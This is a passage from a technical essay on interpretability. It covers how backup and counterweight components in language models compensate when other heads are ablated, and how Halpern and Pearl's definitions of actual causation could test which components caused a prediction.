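where w is the push towards the right answer. Another component, n, has the same activation as b but does not appear in the equation. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever value a takes. Removing b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a is zero. Component n gives exactly the same readings, so no score that uses only each component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can separate the two. Once q is 0, the bracket equals a. Removing b now deletes w, while removing n still does nothing.

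When q and a are limited to 0 and 1, the bracket is "q or a". This is the either-or model, in which b is fully active all along. The triggered-backup model reduces to the same formula if a stands for the backup's readiness and the backup's own output has no variable. We can therefore infer from a high score that a component can take over from the primary, but not whether it was idle beforehand. To find that out, we have to compare the component's own output in the two conditions. B is 1 in both under the either-or model, but goes from 0 to 1 under the triggered-backup model.

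The score can also overlook components that normally oppose the answer. In the cancelling-paths model, removing r raises the margin by 1.7 when c is present and lowers it by 1.0 when c is absent. Because the second effect is smaller in size, r would score below a component that does nothing.

On the name-mover circuit, Gong and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5, and their score reached 0.941. The best of four standard importance scores computed on the intact model, a gradient-based one called AtP*, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reached 0.758. Gong and colleagues' score still placed only four of the eight known backups among the top eight heads, and six in the top 20.

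Removing three other heads with a similar effect on the network did not expose the same backups as removing the name movers. A control experiment used the 16 triples, out of 5,000 sampled at random, that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on the margin and size of the change to the logits. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was 0.40, which is worse than chance. Rescaling by layer normalisation doesn't explain the result for the name movers either, because holding the normalisation factors at their intact values raised their AUC to 0.983.

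The proof covers only measurements on one component at a time, and other measurements on the intact model can do well. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attended from the last position to the correct name gave 0.96, but this works only if we already know what a name mover does.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had found actually produced the compensation. Removing the name movers leaves a margin of about 2.29. When they also froze their top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal, the margin fell by a further 0.90, to about 1.39. Freezing the eight known backups instead lowered the margin by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. But a large drop is not enough to show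 that a method has found the backups, since freezing the top eight heads from AtP*, none of which was a known backup, lowered the margin by 1.36.

Another test compares how a circuit and the full model respond to damage. It removes the name movers from both, and the circuit runs with the outputs of all heads outside it replaced by averages. Incompleteness is the difference between the two resulting falls in the margin. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding the top eight heads lowered it to 0.24, and adding the known backups lowered it only to 0.30, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The lowest figure, 0.18, came from adding heads that had large effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, and only one of these heads was a known backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the response without containing the right components.

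The method has been hard to check on other circuits because only the name-mover circuit has documented backups. The score agreed with the amount of repair each head carried in eleven of twelve other combinations of prompts and primary heads, including some from different circuits, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score also depends on which primary heads the researcher supplies. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74.

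### Restoring a component in a corrupted run

The experiments so far damage a working network, but we can also start from a run that fails and repair part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both as forms of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher chooses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a similar, corrupted prompt that does not. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Another family of definitions of a cause is based on sufficiency.

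The two procedures can find different components. Suppose an output requires both A and B. In the clean run both are on, so corrupting either one stops the output, and we find both. In the corrupted run both are off, and restoring only one leaves the other off, so we find neither. Now suppose either A or B alone is enough. Corrupting one in the clean run leaves the other to produce the output, so we miss both. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the output back, so we find both.

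Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Corrupting parts of a clean run identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run identifies only the neuron. Its clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it is enough even if the earlier components stay corrupted.

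They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but restoring would not find a fully dormant backup. In the triggered-backup model, B is 0 in the clean run, so copying its clean value into the corrupted run does nothing. Copying P restores the answer, and so does copying R, because a ready backup switches on when P is absent. Restoring can therefore distinguish two structures that look alike under ablation, because restoring either component of an either-or pair brings the answer back, while restoring a dormant backup does not.

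This works only if the corrupted prompt disables the backup as well as the primary. If R stayed at 1, B would take over and there would be no failure to repair. Replacing every name in a name-mover prompt should disable both, since neither would have "Mary" to copy. The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will reveal the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that identify the required answer as a country.

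*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole circuits. It sorts the edges entering a component, which are the connections that carry other components' outputs to it, into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, and an OR gate needs at least one. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently, so losing two does more damage than losing one.

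Their toy example is a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1. If x is the sum of the outputs, an MLP that computes max(0, x − 1) acts as an AND gate, because it gives 1 with both heads and 0 with only one. An MLP that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x) acts as an OR gate, because it gives 1 with one head or both. For the ADDER gate, they changed one head's output to 1.5 and let the MLP pass on the sum. Removing one head then lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.5 or 1.

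Corrupting the clean run finds both heads in the AND and ADDER gates, but in the OR gate the result depends on the search method. A greedy search corrupts one head and leaves it corrupted because the output doesn't change. The other head is now essential, so the search keeps it. Which head it keeps therefore depends on which it tests first. A method that estimates each edge's effect with every other edge intact finds neither head. Most methods for finding circuits work by corrupting clean runs, so they tend to return an arbitrary part of each set of alternatives or miss the whole set.

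Restoring a corrupted run has the opposite weakness, so comparing the two circuits reveals the gates. Chen and colleagues label an edge AND if it appears only in the circuit found by corrupting, OR if only in the one found by restoring, and ADDER if in both. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component in GPT-2 small, on the name-mover task. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also relies on the asymmetry between corrupting and restoring.

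The comparison works only if both searches are about equally strict. If the corrupting search keeps more edges, some ADDER edges will appear only in its circuit and look like AND edges. If the restoring search keeps more, some ADDER edges will look like OR edges instead. Chen and colleagues found the fewest signs of such errors when the two circuits were about the same size, so they matched the sizes throughout.

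The measured proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates in real circuits depend heavily on the search method. On three language tasks, a greedy method called ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. A gradient-based method found far fewer OR edges, and a method that learns which edges to keep found few AND or OR edges and many ADDER edges. Matching the sizes of the two circuits being compared also affects the counts, because two circuits with the same number of edges must have equally many edges outside their overlap. The numbers of AND and OR edges will then be equal whatever the network is like. The finding that ADDER gates contribute most to the output seems more informative, since it held across tasks and methods.

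The gates also made sense given what the heads do. Almost all the edges into an OR gate came from heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. The three name movers' connections to the output formed an ADDER gate, which fits with their joint and separate effects being nearly equal.

Additive effects can look redundant, depending on what we measure. In the additive model with a threshold, both searches find all three heads if we measure the margin, but none if we record only the token.

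### Changing a component's strength by degrees

A complete removal gives only one point on a curve, which Ahmad and colleagues argue is not enough to distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to it. They therefore varied the strength of an upstream signal, which they call the dose. A dose of +1 is the component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them.

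In an ordinary ablation, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, an activation of 2 is a dose of 0 and an activation of 1 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well beyond its value on the partner prompt. The same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

Their main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then selected later neurons and directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. At each dose, they measured how much the margin for the right verdict depended on each one, by replacing its activation with the one it took on the partner prompt.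 The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. A component with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens. They call a component with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off.

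The weights alone also partly predicted how steep a slope was. Components whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes into the residual stream tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This suggests that the slopes reflect connections the model always has, though the same measure predicted each component's normal effect about equally well.

For GPT-2 small, they used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made partner prompts by swapping the two names. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. These were five of the known backups, the negative name mover 10.7 and, surprisingly, the regular name mover 10.0. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.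 Head 11.10 responded along a curve, apparently because it receives the core's signal largely through 10.7. When they fixed 10.7 at its partner value along with the core, 11.10's response became a straight line.

These results point to cancelling paths because of the response near the normal dose. A dormant backup should switch on only after a larger loss in the primary, not after a slight weakening. If the response is a straight line from the normal value onwards, however, even a slight weakening changes the later component's contribution. The route through that component must then already oppose the core's signal, as the route through r does in the cancelling-paths model, and ablation removes that existing opposition.

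A negative slope means that more signal from the core makes the component support the right answer less. A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer overall in the intact model if its own contribution is large enough.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active, but some of their measurements fit Ahmad and colleagues' account better. The known backups already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above normal, with no sign of a threshold.

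Their account of where the compensation came from is also revealing. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the margin.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution grew by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so about half of the gain came from heads outside the documented backup group. These other heads, which include 10.7 and 11.10, went from opposing the right answer on balance to supporting it, just as r does when we remove c. Freezing the known backups gives a similar result. The margin was still about 1.7, whereas by subtraction it would have been about 0.05 if nothing had compensated for the name movers.

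The backups themselves match neither small model. Unlike B, they are active in the intact run, and unlike r, they support the answer there. If s is the fraction of the name movers' output that remains, the equation

backup contribution = 1.68 − 1.11s

gives the right values at both ends. It describes heads that always help but that the name movers partly hold back.

There are good reasons not to treat this as settled. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show a smooth response, but not specifically a linear one. In the true-or-false experiments, a quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses considerably better than a straight line did. Their results for GPT-2 small involve only ten heads, and two of the seven that followed the line no longer did so reliably once the fit excluded the normal dose. They also say they cannot rule out components that are inactive in the intact model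 and switch on only after ablation.

The two groups disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear case of a backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that its slope was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments differ enough to explain the disagreement, since Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues moved two of them towards their values on another prompt. We would expect a triggered backup to respond to a complete loss but not to moderate changes.

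Averaging over prompts is a further problem for both groups. Suppose a backup switches on abruptly on every prompt, but does so when the primary falls to 90% of its normal strength on some prompts, 80% on others, and so on down to zero. The backup's average response would then rise in nearly a straight line as the primary weakens, so a straight-line average is weaker evidence against triggered backups than it looks.

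Both mechanisms may well operate at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten heads that act as name movers from GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. The rest of the network recovered 0.97 of the lost margin. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted and which did so less after the removal. Another 0.51 came from the combined changes in all other heads and MLPs, and the remainder came from layer normalisation. They call the 0.51 a backup response, but it is a net figure for everything outside the suppression heads, so it could include weaker suppression by other components as well as components that switched on.

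The balance also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed about 0.8 of the margin from several models in the Pythia family and froze the components that responded. The table shows how far the margin fell in the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Everything free to respond | Backups frozen | Backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
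| Pythia 12B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, most of the compensation disappeared only when the suppression heads could no longer respond. In the large model, freezing the backups made more difference. Standing opposition may therefore explain much of the compensation in small models, including GPT-2 small, but less of it in larger ones.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the primary heads' output only from the inputs to selected later heads. The suppression heads' contributions rose, but the backups' contributions hardly changed, although they had risen when the primary heads were removed entirely. So the backups must have been responding to a change elsewhere in the network, rather than directly to the missing signal.

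Combining this method with small changes in signal strength would let us decide between the two accounts. For each prompt separately, we would change the strength of the copy of the primary's output that a candidate reads, while leaving the copy that reaches the logits alone. In the cancelling-paths model, weakening the signal to the candidate by 10% moves r from −1.7 to −1.43, and strengthening it by 10% moves r to −1.97. In the triggered-backup model, B should stay at 0 in both cases and switch on only when the signal is weakened further.

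Strengthening the signal is especially useful because a dormant backup already contributes nothing and so cannot contribute less, whereas a counterweight should oppose the signal more strongly. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tried this, since they only lowered the signal from its normal value. For backups that respond only indirectly, the test would also have to change the signal along the routes through other components. Otherwise, a counterweight that responds through an intermediate head would not respond and would look like a dormant backup.

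## Testing for a cause by holding other components fixed

In the triggered-backup model, removing the primary head P leaves the answer unchanged because the backup B switches on. If we remove P and also keep B at 0, its value in the normal run, the answer disappears. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based a definition of actual cause on this kind of hidden dependence in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015.

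Halpern and Pearl illustrate the idea in *Causes and Explanations* with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives. Fire A fails the but-for test, since fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. But if firefighters had reached the house after fire A arrived and before fire B could, whether the house burned down would depend on fire A. Halpern and Pearl call this supposed situation a contingency. It is hard to decide which contingencies to allow. If we allow the contingency that fire A never started, the outcome depends on fire B, even though fire B did not burn the house down.

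### The three conditions

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets us test a candidate cause while holding other variables at their actual values, but not while changing them to anything else. The definition applies to one causal model in one context, which for a neural network means one prompt. A candidate cause, written X = x, is one or more variables having particular values. It is an actual cause of an effect if and only if it meets three conditions.

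- Actuality: X really has the value x, and the effect really occurs.
- Dependence under a contingency: for some set W of other variables, the effect does not occur if we hold everything in W at its actual value and change X to some other value x′.
- Minimality: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

W can be empty, which reduces the second condition to the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. The minimality condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

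Halpern calls the set W, the values we hold it at and the contrast value x′ together a *witness* to X = x being a cause. If X consists of several variables, each one is *part of a cause*. He remarks that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

### Verdicts on three small models

The table shows the interventions that matter in the either-or, triggered-backup and cancelling-paths models. In the cancelling-paths model, the effect is L being above 0, which means the network chooses the right token.

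| Model and actual values | Change | Held at its actual value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or: A = 1, B = 1, Y = 1 | A to 0 | Nothing, or B at 1 | Y = 0 or 1 = 1 |
| Either-or | A and B to 0 | Nothing | Y = 0 or 0 = 0 |
| Triggered backup: P = 1, R = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 | P to 0 | Nothing | B = 1, so Y = 0 or 1 = 1 |
| Triggered backup | P to 0 | B at 0 | Y = 0 or 0 = 0 |
| Triggered backup | R to 0 | Nothing, P, B or both | P is still 1, so Y = 1 |
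| Cancelling paths: c = 1, r = −1.7, L = 1.3 | c to 0 | Nothing | r = 1.0, so L = 1.0 |
| Cancelling paths | c to 0 | r at −1.7 | L = 0 − 1.7 = −1.7 |
| Cancelling paths | r to 1.0 | c at 1 | L = 3 + 1.0 = 4.0 |

In the either-or model, no contingency makes Y depend on A alone, because the only other variable is B and its actual value is enough to keep Y at 1. Changing A and B together removes the answer, so the two heads are jointly a cause and each is part of that cause. If the answer had needed both heads (Y = A and B), each would have passed the but-for test and been a cause by itself. The 2015 version therefore distinguishes cases where either head is enough from cases where both are needed, which Halpern considers a point in its favour.

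In the triggered-backup model, P is a cause, and its witness is B held at 0 with P changed to 0. R is not a cause, because P stays at 1 whatever we do to R. R is also not part of a cause. Setting P and R to 0 together would remove the answer, but P alone already meets the second condition, so the pair is not minimal. Halpern treats Suzy and Billy the same way. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. The verdict depends on including B in the model, because without B the case becomes the either-or model.

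The last three rows show that c is an actual cause of the right token, even though removing c alone barely changes L. L falls to −1.7 when c is removed and r is held at its original value.

Whether r counts as a cause depends on the values we let it take. As c goes from 1 to 0, r goes from −1.7 to 1.0, and no value in that range brings L below zero. If we let r fall to −4, then L = 3 − 4 = −1, and r = −1.7 counts as a cause of the right answer only because r could have lowered L further.

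### Why the definition changed twice

The 2001 version allowed more contingencies because it let us set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. We could show that A caused Y in the either-or model by supposing that B was 0. Both heads then counted as causes in their own right.

This freedom creates a problem in the triggered-backup model. If we set P to 0, Y depends on R, so the idle backup looks like a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a requirement of sufficiency. With X at its actual value and W at its new values, the effect must still occur even if we return any subset of the remaining variables to their actual values. R fails this requirement because, with P at 0 and R at 1, returning B to its actual value of 0 makes Y 0. P passes with R = 0 as its contingency, because Y is then 1 if P is 1 and 0 if P is 0.

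Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a case that this requirement did not handle. In Halpern's retelling, a prisoner dies if C loads and fires a gun, or if A loads a gun and B fires it. A loads the gun, B does not fire it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. A's loading contributed nothing to the death, but the 2001 version counts it as a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. An attention head is in A's position if it writes useful information into the residual stream but no later head reads that information on the given prompt.

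The 2005 update blocks this verdict by requiring the effect to occur even if we make only some of the changes in W. If we stop C from shooting and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. Under the 2001 version a cause is always a single variable. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that under the update a cause can be an irreducible set of variables, a side effect that Halpern and Pearl missed at first.

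One of the remaining counterexamples, from the philosopher Brad Weslake, involves a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on and A seems to have nothing to do with it. But if B were at 1 instead, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0, because then no two switches would match. Both older versions therefore count A's position as a cause. The 2015 version does not, because B was never at 1.

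Halpern bases the modification on how we would defend the claim that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. We would point out that her rock hit it and his did not, which is a fact about the actual situation. Restricting W to actual values also makes the sufficiency requirement unnecessary, because holding X and other variables at their actual values reproduces what happened, including the effect.

The 2015 version is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier versions. Under all three, P and c are causes and R is not. The versions differ on the either-or model, where each head is a cause under the earlier two and part of a cause under the 2015 version.

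### Running the test on a network

We can test the second condition directly. We run the prompt normally and record every activation. We then run it again, replace the candidate's output with its contrast value, write the recorded activations into the components in W, and let everything else recompute. If the model's output changes, W is a witness. Researchers already use this freezing experiment to find which components compensate for the loss of another.

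Freezing a component makes a difference only if it is downstream of the candidate, since the others keep their normal values anyway. Even so, heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small each have 24 later heads and three later MLPs. These 27 components give about 134 million possible sets W for each candidate and contrast value.

Freezing all 27 would isolate the candidate's direct effect, but it can also hide dependence. In an example from Halpern, A switches on both B and C, and either of them is enough for D. If we remove A and freeze nothing, D disappears. If we freeze B or C at its normal value, D stays, and A seems irrelevant. Hitchcock's basic method of testing one route at a time therefore misses A, although A passes the plain but-for test. It could also miss an S-inhibition head that supplies several name movers. A full search has to include small sets W and the empty set.

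Gong and colleagues' figures for the name-mover circuit show the effect of different choices of W. In each row of the table, the three name movers are set to zero. The value in the last row is calculated rather than measured, by subtracting the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 from the intact margin of 2.57.

| Held at normal values | Average margin for the right name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.29 |
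| Eight known backups | 1.72 |
| Top eight heads by conditional co-ablation | 1.39 |
| Top eight heads by AtP* | 0.93 |
| Everything else | 0.05 |

These figures are averages, but an actual-cause claim concerns one prompt. If we treat them as figures for a single typical prompt, the model still chooses "Mary" in every row. The margin shrinks, but not nearly enough to change the name, even with the known backups frozen. None of these sets is a witness to the claim that the name movers caused the choice of "Mary" over "John".

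A few failed attempts do not refute the claim, because the definition requires only one witness, meaning one set of components to hold fixed. Another set might work, especially one that includes the components that compensate and leaves out any that would make the loss worse. The margin in the last row is also so close to zero that the answer must vary from prompt to prompt. If individual margins were spread evenly around 0.05, the name would change on nearly half of the prompts.

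### If the name changes, or only the margin

Suppose that on some prompt the model does switch to "John" when we remove the name movers and freeze the backups. The three heads together then meet the second condition, but we still have to check minimality by removing one or two of them at a time. If removing 9.9 alone changes the name under some choice of W, then 9.9 is a cause by itself and the trio is not. If the name changes only when we remove all three, the trio is the cause and 9.9 is part of it.

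If the margin shrinks but stays positive for every W, the name movers are not a cause of the choice by themselves, but they may be part of a larger cause. The eight known backups contribute 0.57 in the intact model. Removing them along with the name movers, with everything else frozen, would take the typical margin to 2.57 − 2.52 − 0.57 = −0.52, and "John" would win. Not all eleven heads are needed, though. Head 10.6, one of the backups, contributes 0.07, so removing just that head and the name movers would bring the margin to about −0.02. The cause would then include a head that researchers call a backup, because that head was already contributing in the normal run.

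The name movers can also cause an effect other than the choice of name, such as a margin above 2. Removing them leaves a margin of 2.29, so they fail the but-for test for this effect. Removing them with the known backups frozen leaves a margin of 1.72. On these average figures, the name movers jointly cause the margin to exceed 2, or contain a smaller set that does, even though the same experiment does not show that they caused the answer. Saying only that the name movers "caused the output" does not distinguish these two effects.

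The definition does not require the components in W to be backups, and the AtP* heads include none of the known backups. A successful witness is therefore evidence that the candidate was a cause, but it does not show which components would have taken over.

### Cases with the same equations

In 2007 Ned Hall argued that a definition based on structural equations alone cannot always be right, because the correct verdict about what caused the outcome can differ between two situations with the same equations. Halpern illustrates the problem with an example from Hitchcock. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives.

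Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the victim's survival. But the victim survives if either the assassin holds back or the bodyguard gives the antidote, and both happen. The same either-or model describes a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would start, when both occur. In that case, it seems reasonable to count both as causes. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore count the antidote as a cause if it counts the match as one.

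A network has the same structure when a head blocks "John" on a prompt where nothing was promoting "John". The network predicts "Mary" if nothing promotes "John" or if the head blocks it, and here both are true. The blocking is a cause of "Mary" under the 2001 and 2005 versions, but only part of a cause under the 2015 version, together with the absence of any promotion. Halpern finds the corresponding verdict about the bodyguard not so unreasonable, though he concedes that intuitions may differ.

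Hall also considered a stricter definition, the H-account, which lets us change variables off the path from cause to effect only if everything on the path keeps its actual value. Halpern's objection involves two people who vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine that counts the votes before announcing the result. To show that the first vote mattered, we have to suppose that the second voter abstained. But this changes the machine's total from 2 to 1, and the total lies on the path from the first vote to the result, so neither vote is a cause on the H-account. The objection applies especially to transformers, because the residual stream is such a total. If two heads are each enough for the answer, silencing one changes the sum through which the other acts, so the H-account would count neither as a cause.

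### Normal and abnormal contingencies

The usual reply to Hall is to add information about what is normal. Halpern starts from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that people more readily imagine undoing the exceptional parts of a story than the routine ones. Someone who leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of bad traffic will blame the traffic, although leaving ten minutes earlier would also have helped.

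To formalise this, Halpern ranks every possible combination of values, which he calls a world. Worlds of rank 0 are reasonably likely, and worlds with higher ranks are less likely. A contingency counts only if the world that results from it and the change to the candidate has a rank no higher than the actual world's. The antidote is then meant to no longer count as a cause, because showing that it is one requires imagining that the assassin poisoned the coffee.

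The ranks that Halpern suggests do not quite achieve this. Coffee with nothing added has rank 0, coffee with either poison or antidote has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. The actual world, with antidote only, therefore ties with the world with poison only, and the rule permits ties, so the contingency is still allowed. Halpern had considered a rule without ties but rejected it because no vote for the winner would then count as a cause in a 6–5 election where all voting patterns are equally normal. The reply works if poisoning coffee is less normal than adding an antidote, which is plausible but is an extra assumption.

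*Graded Causation and Defaults* replaces the ranks with a more flexible ordering of worlds and allows one event to be more of a cause than another. It also uses the ordering to explain why people disagree about causes. Suppose a homeowner is away in hot weather, a neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count the neighbour's inaction as a cause of the flowers' death, and others count only the weather. These philosophers may accept all the same equations but disagree about what is normal.

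Some limit on contrast values is hard to avoid in a network. In another of Halpern's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom forgets to treat his patient. The patient would also have recovered if any of the other 99 had stepped in, but we do not want to blame them. Similarly, without limits on contrast values, almost every head in GPT-2 small counts as a cause of "Mary" because it did not take some extreme value that would have changed the answer.

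### What a default activation would be

It is harder to say what is normal for a head than for a cup of coffee. We could define normal as what the head does most often, but that depends on which text we choose. Across ordinary text, a name mover may spend most of its time doing something other than copying a name. Imagining it silent then returns it to its usual state, so it can count as a cause of the answer. Across the prompts that researchers use to study the name-mover circuit, it copies a name nearly every time, so imagining it silent departs from its usual state. A strict rule about normality could then exclude the intervention that would show the head to be a cause.

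Requiring each component to have a typical value is not enough either, because a combination of typical values can be very unusual. This matters for the cancelling-paths model, which resembles a second bodyguard story. In this story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and would have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. All three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we keep the poison and remove the antidote. Similarly, c counts as a cause of the right answer because L falls below zero if we remove c but keep the opposition it produced.

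Halpern agrees that the verdict about the antidote is unreasonable, and replies that a world with the poison but no antidote contradicts the story, so it is too abnormal to count. If we accept this reply, c is no longer a cause of the token either. But the same standard may also rule out P as a cause in the triggered-backup model. P counts as a cause under the 2015 version only if we allow a world in which P is silent and the backup is ready but does nothing, and that world contradicts the equation for B just as directly.

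The older versions can still count P as a cause, because they allow us to set R to 0, which leaves P inactive and the backup without input. This world satisfies the equation for B, and an ordinary prompt with no name to copy could produce it. No such world exists for c, because when c is 0 the equations make r equal to 1.0 and L stays positive. So when combined with a rule against contradicting the equations downstream, the older versions count a primary head with a dormant backup as a cause, but not a component that mostly offsets its own harm. The 2015 version excludes both with the same rule and includes both without it.

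Freezing components can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Later layers may respond to them erratically, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the candidate cause. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the test with contrast values from several ordinary prompts. They can also try to disable a backup through its inputs instead of freezing its output, although this may be difficult when the primary and the backup use the same information.

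Frozen runs are still useful for testing claims about what happened on one prompt. The backup was inactive on that prompt, so keeping it inactive limits the comparison to the process that actually ran. The case for excluding frozen runs is stronger when the claim is about what the network would do in a situation it might really face.

### How much an exact search costs

Checking a proposed witness takes only one run of the network, but finding one may take much longer. Halpern proves that, for a single candidate variable, the problem under the 2015 version is NP-complete, so no known method always finds a witness quickly. For a candidate with several variables, we must also show that no smaller subset of them would suffice. The older versions are harder still, because for each contingency we must also search through all the ways of undoing some of the changes.

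In a search for all causes, we can change each variable, hold it at its actual value, or let it recompute. With one contrast value per variable, this gives 3ⁿ combinations for n variables, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes every minimal cause of a network's prediction under the 2015 definition. The variables are features of the input, such as an applicant's income, and structural equations describe how the features affect one another. The network is treated as a fixed function from features to a score, so its heads and neurons are not considered as possible causes.

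In their running example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Lowering the expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow does not change the classification, because for this applicant the equations then switch unsecured exposure on, which keeps the risk high. If we remove the negative cashflow and hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, off, the applicant becomes low risk, so negative cashflow is also a cause. Cashflow corresponds to P and exposure to B.

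The algorithm saves time by testing many contingencies at once. It leaves some variables undecided between "held" and "recomputed", and calculates the highest and lowest scores the network could give across those options. If no score in that range would change the prediction, it discards the whole group. If every score would change it, the algorithm has found a witness. Otherwise, it splits the group in two by deciding one more variable, and repeats the calculation on each half.

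Strobel and colleagues solved every synthetic test with up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, within a limit of 180 seconds per case. The median time at 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Exhaustive search reached only 20 variables, where its median time was 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new method. Varying the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units, with ten input variables, had little effect on the running time, so the number of candidate variables is the main obstacle.

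Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A method that stops at the first cause it finds will therefore usually miss others. Strobel and colleagues also tested a network that selects households in a US food-assistance programme for error reviews. When they ignored the dependencies between features, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. The corresponding mistake in a transformer would be to vary heads as though later heads did not respond to earlier ones.

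Applying this algorithm to a transformer's components would require changes to the method as well as more computing power. The algorithm relies on variables that are either 0 or 1, but activations are continuous, and Strobel and colleagues note that their guarantees do not carry over to continuous variables as they stand. Researchers could make the choices finite again by restricting each head to its normal output, one contrast output or a recomputed one. They would still have to propagate the bounds on the score through attention layers, which are much more complex than the stacks of ReLU units in these experiments.

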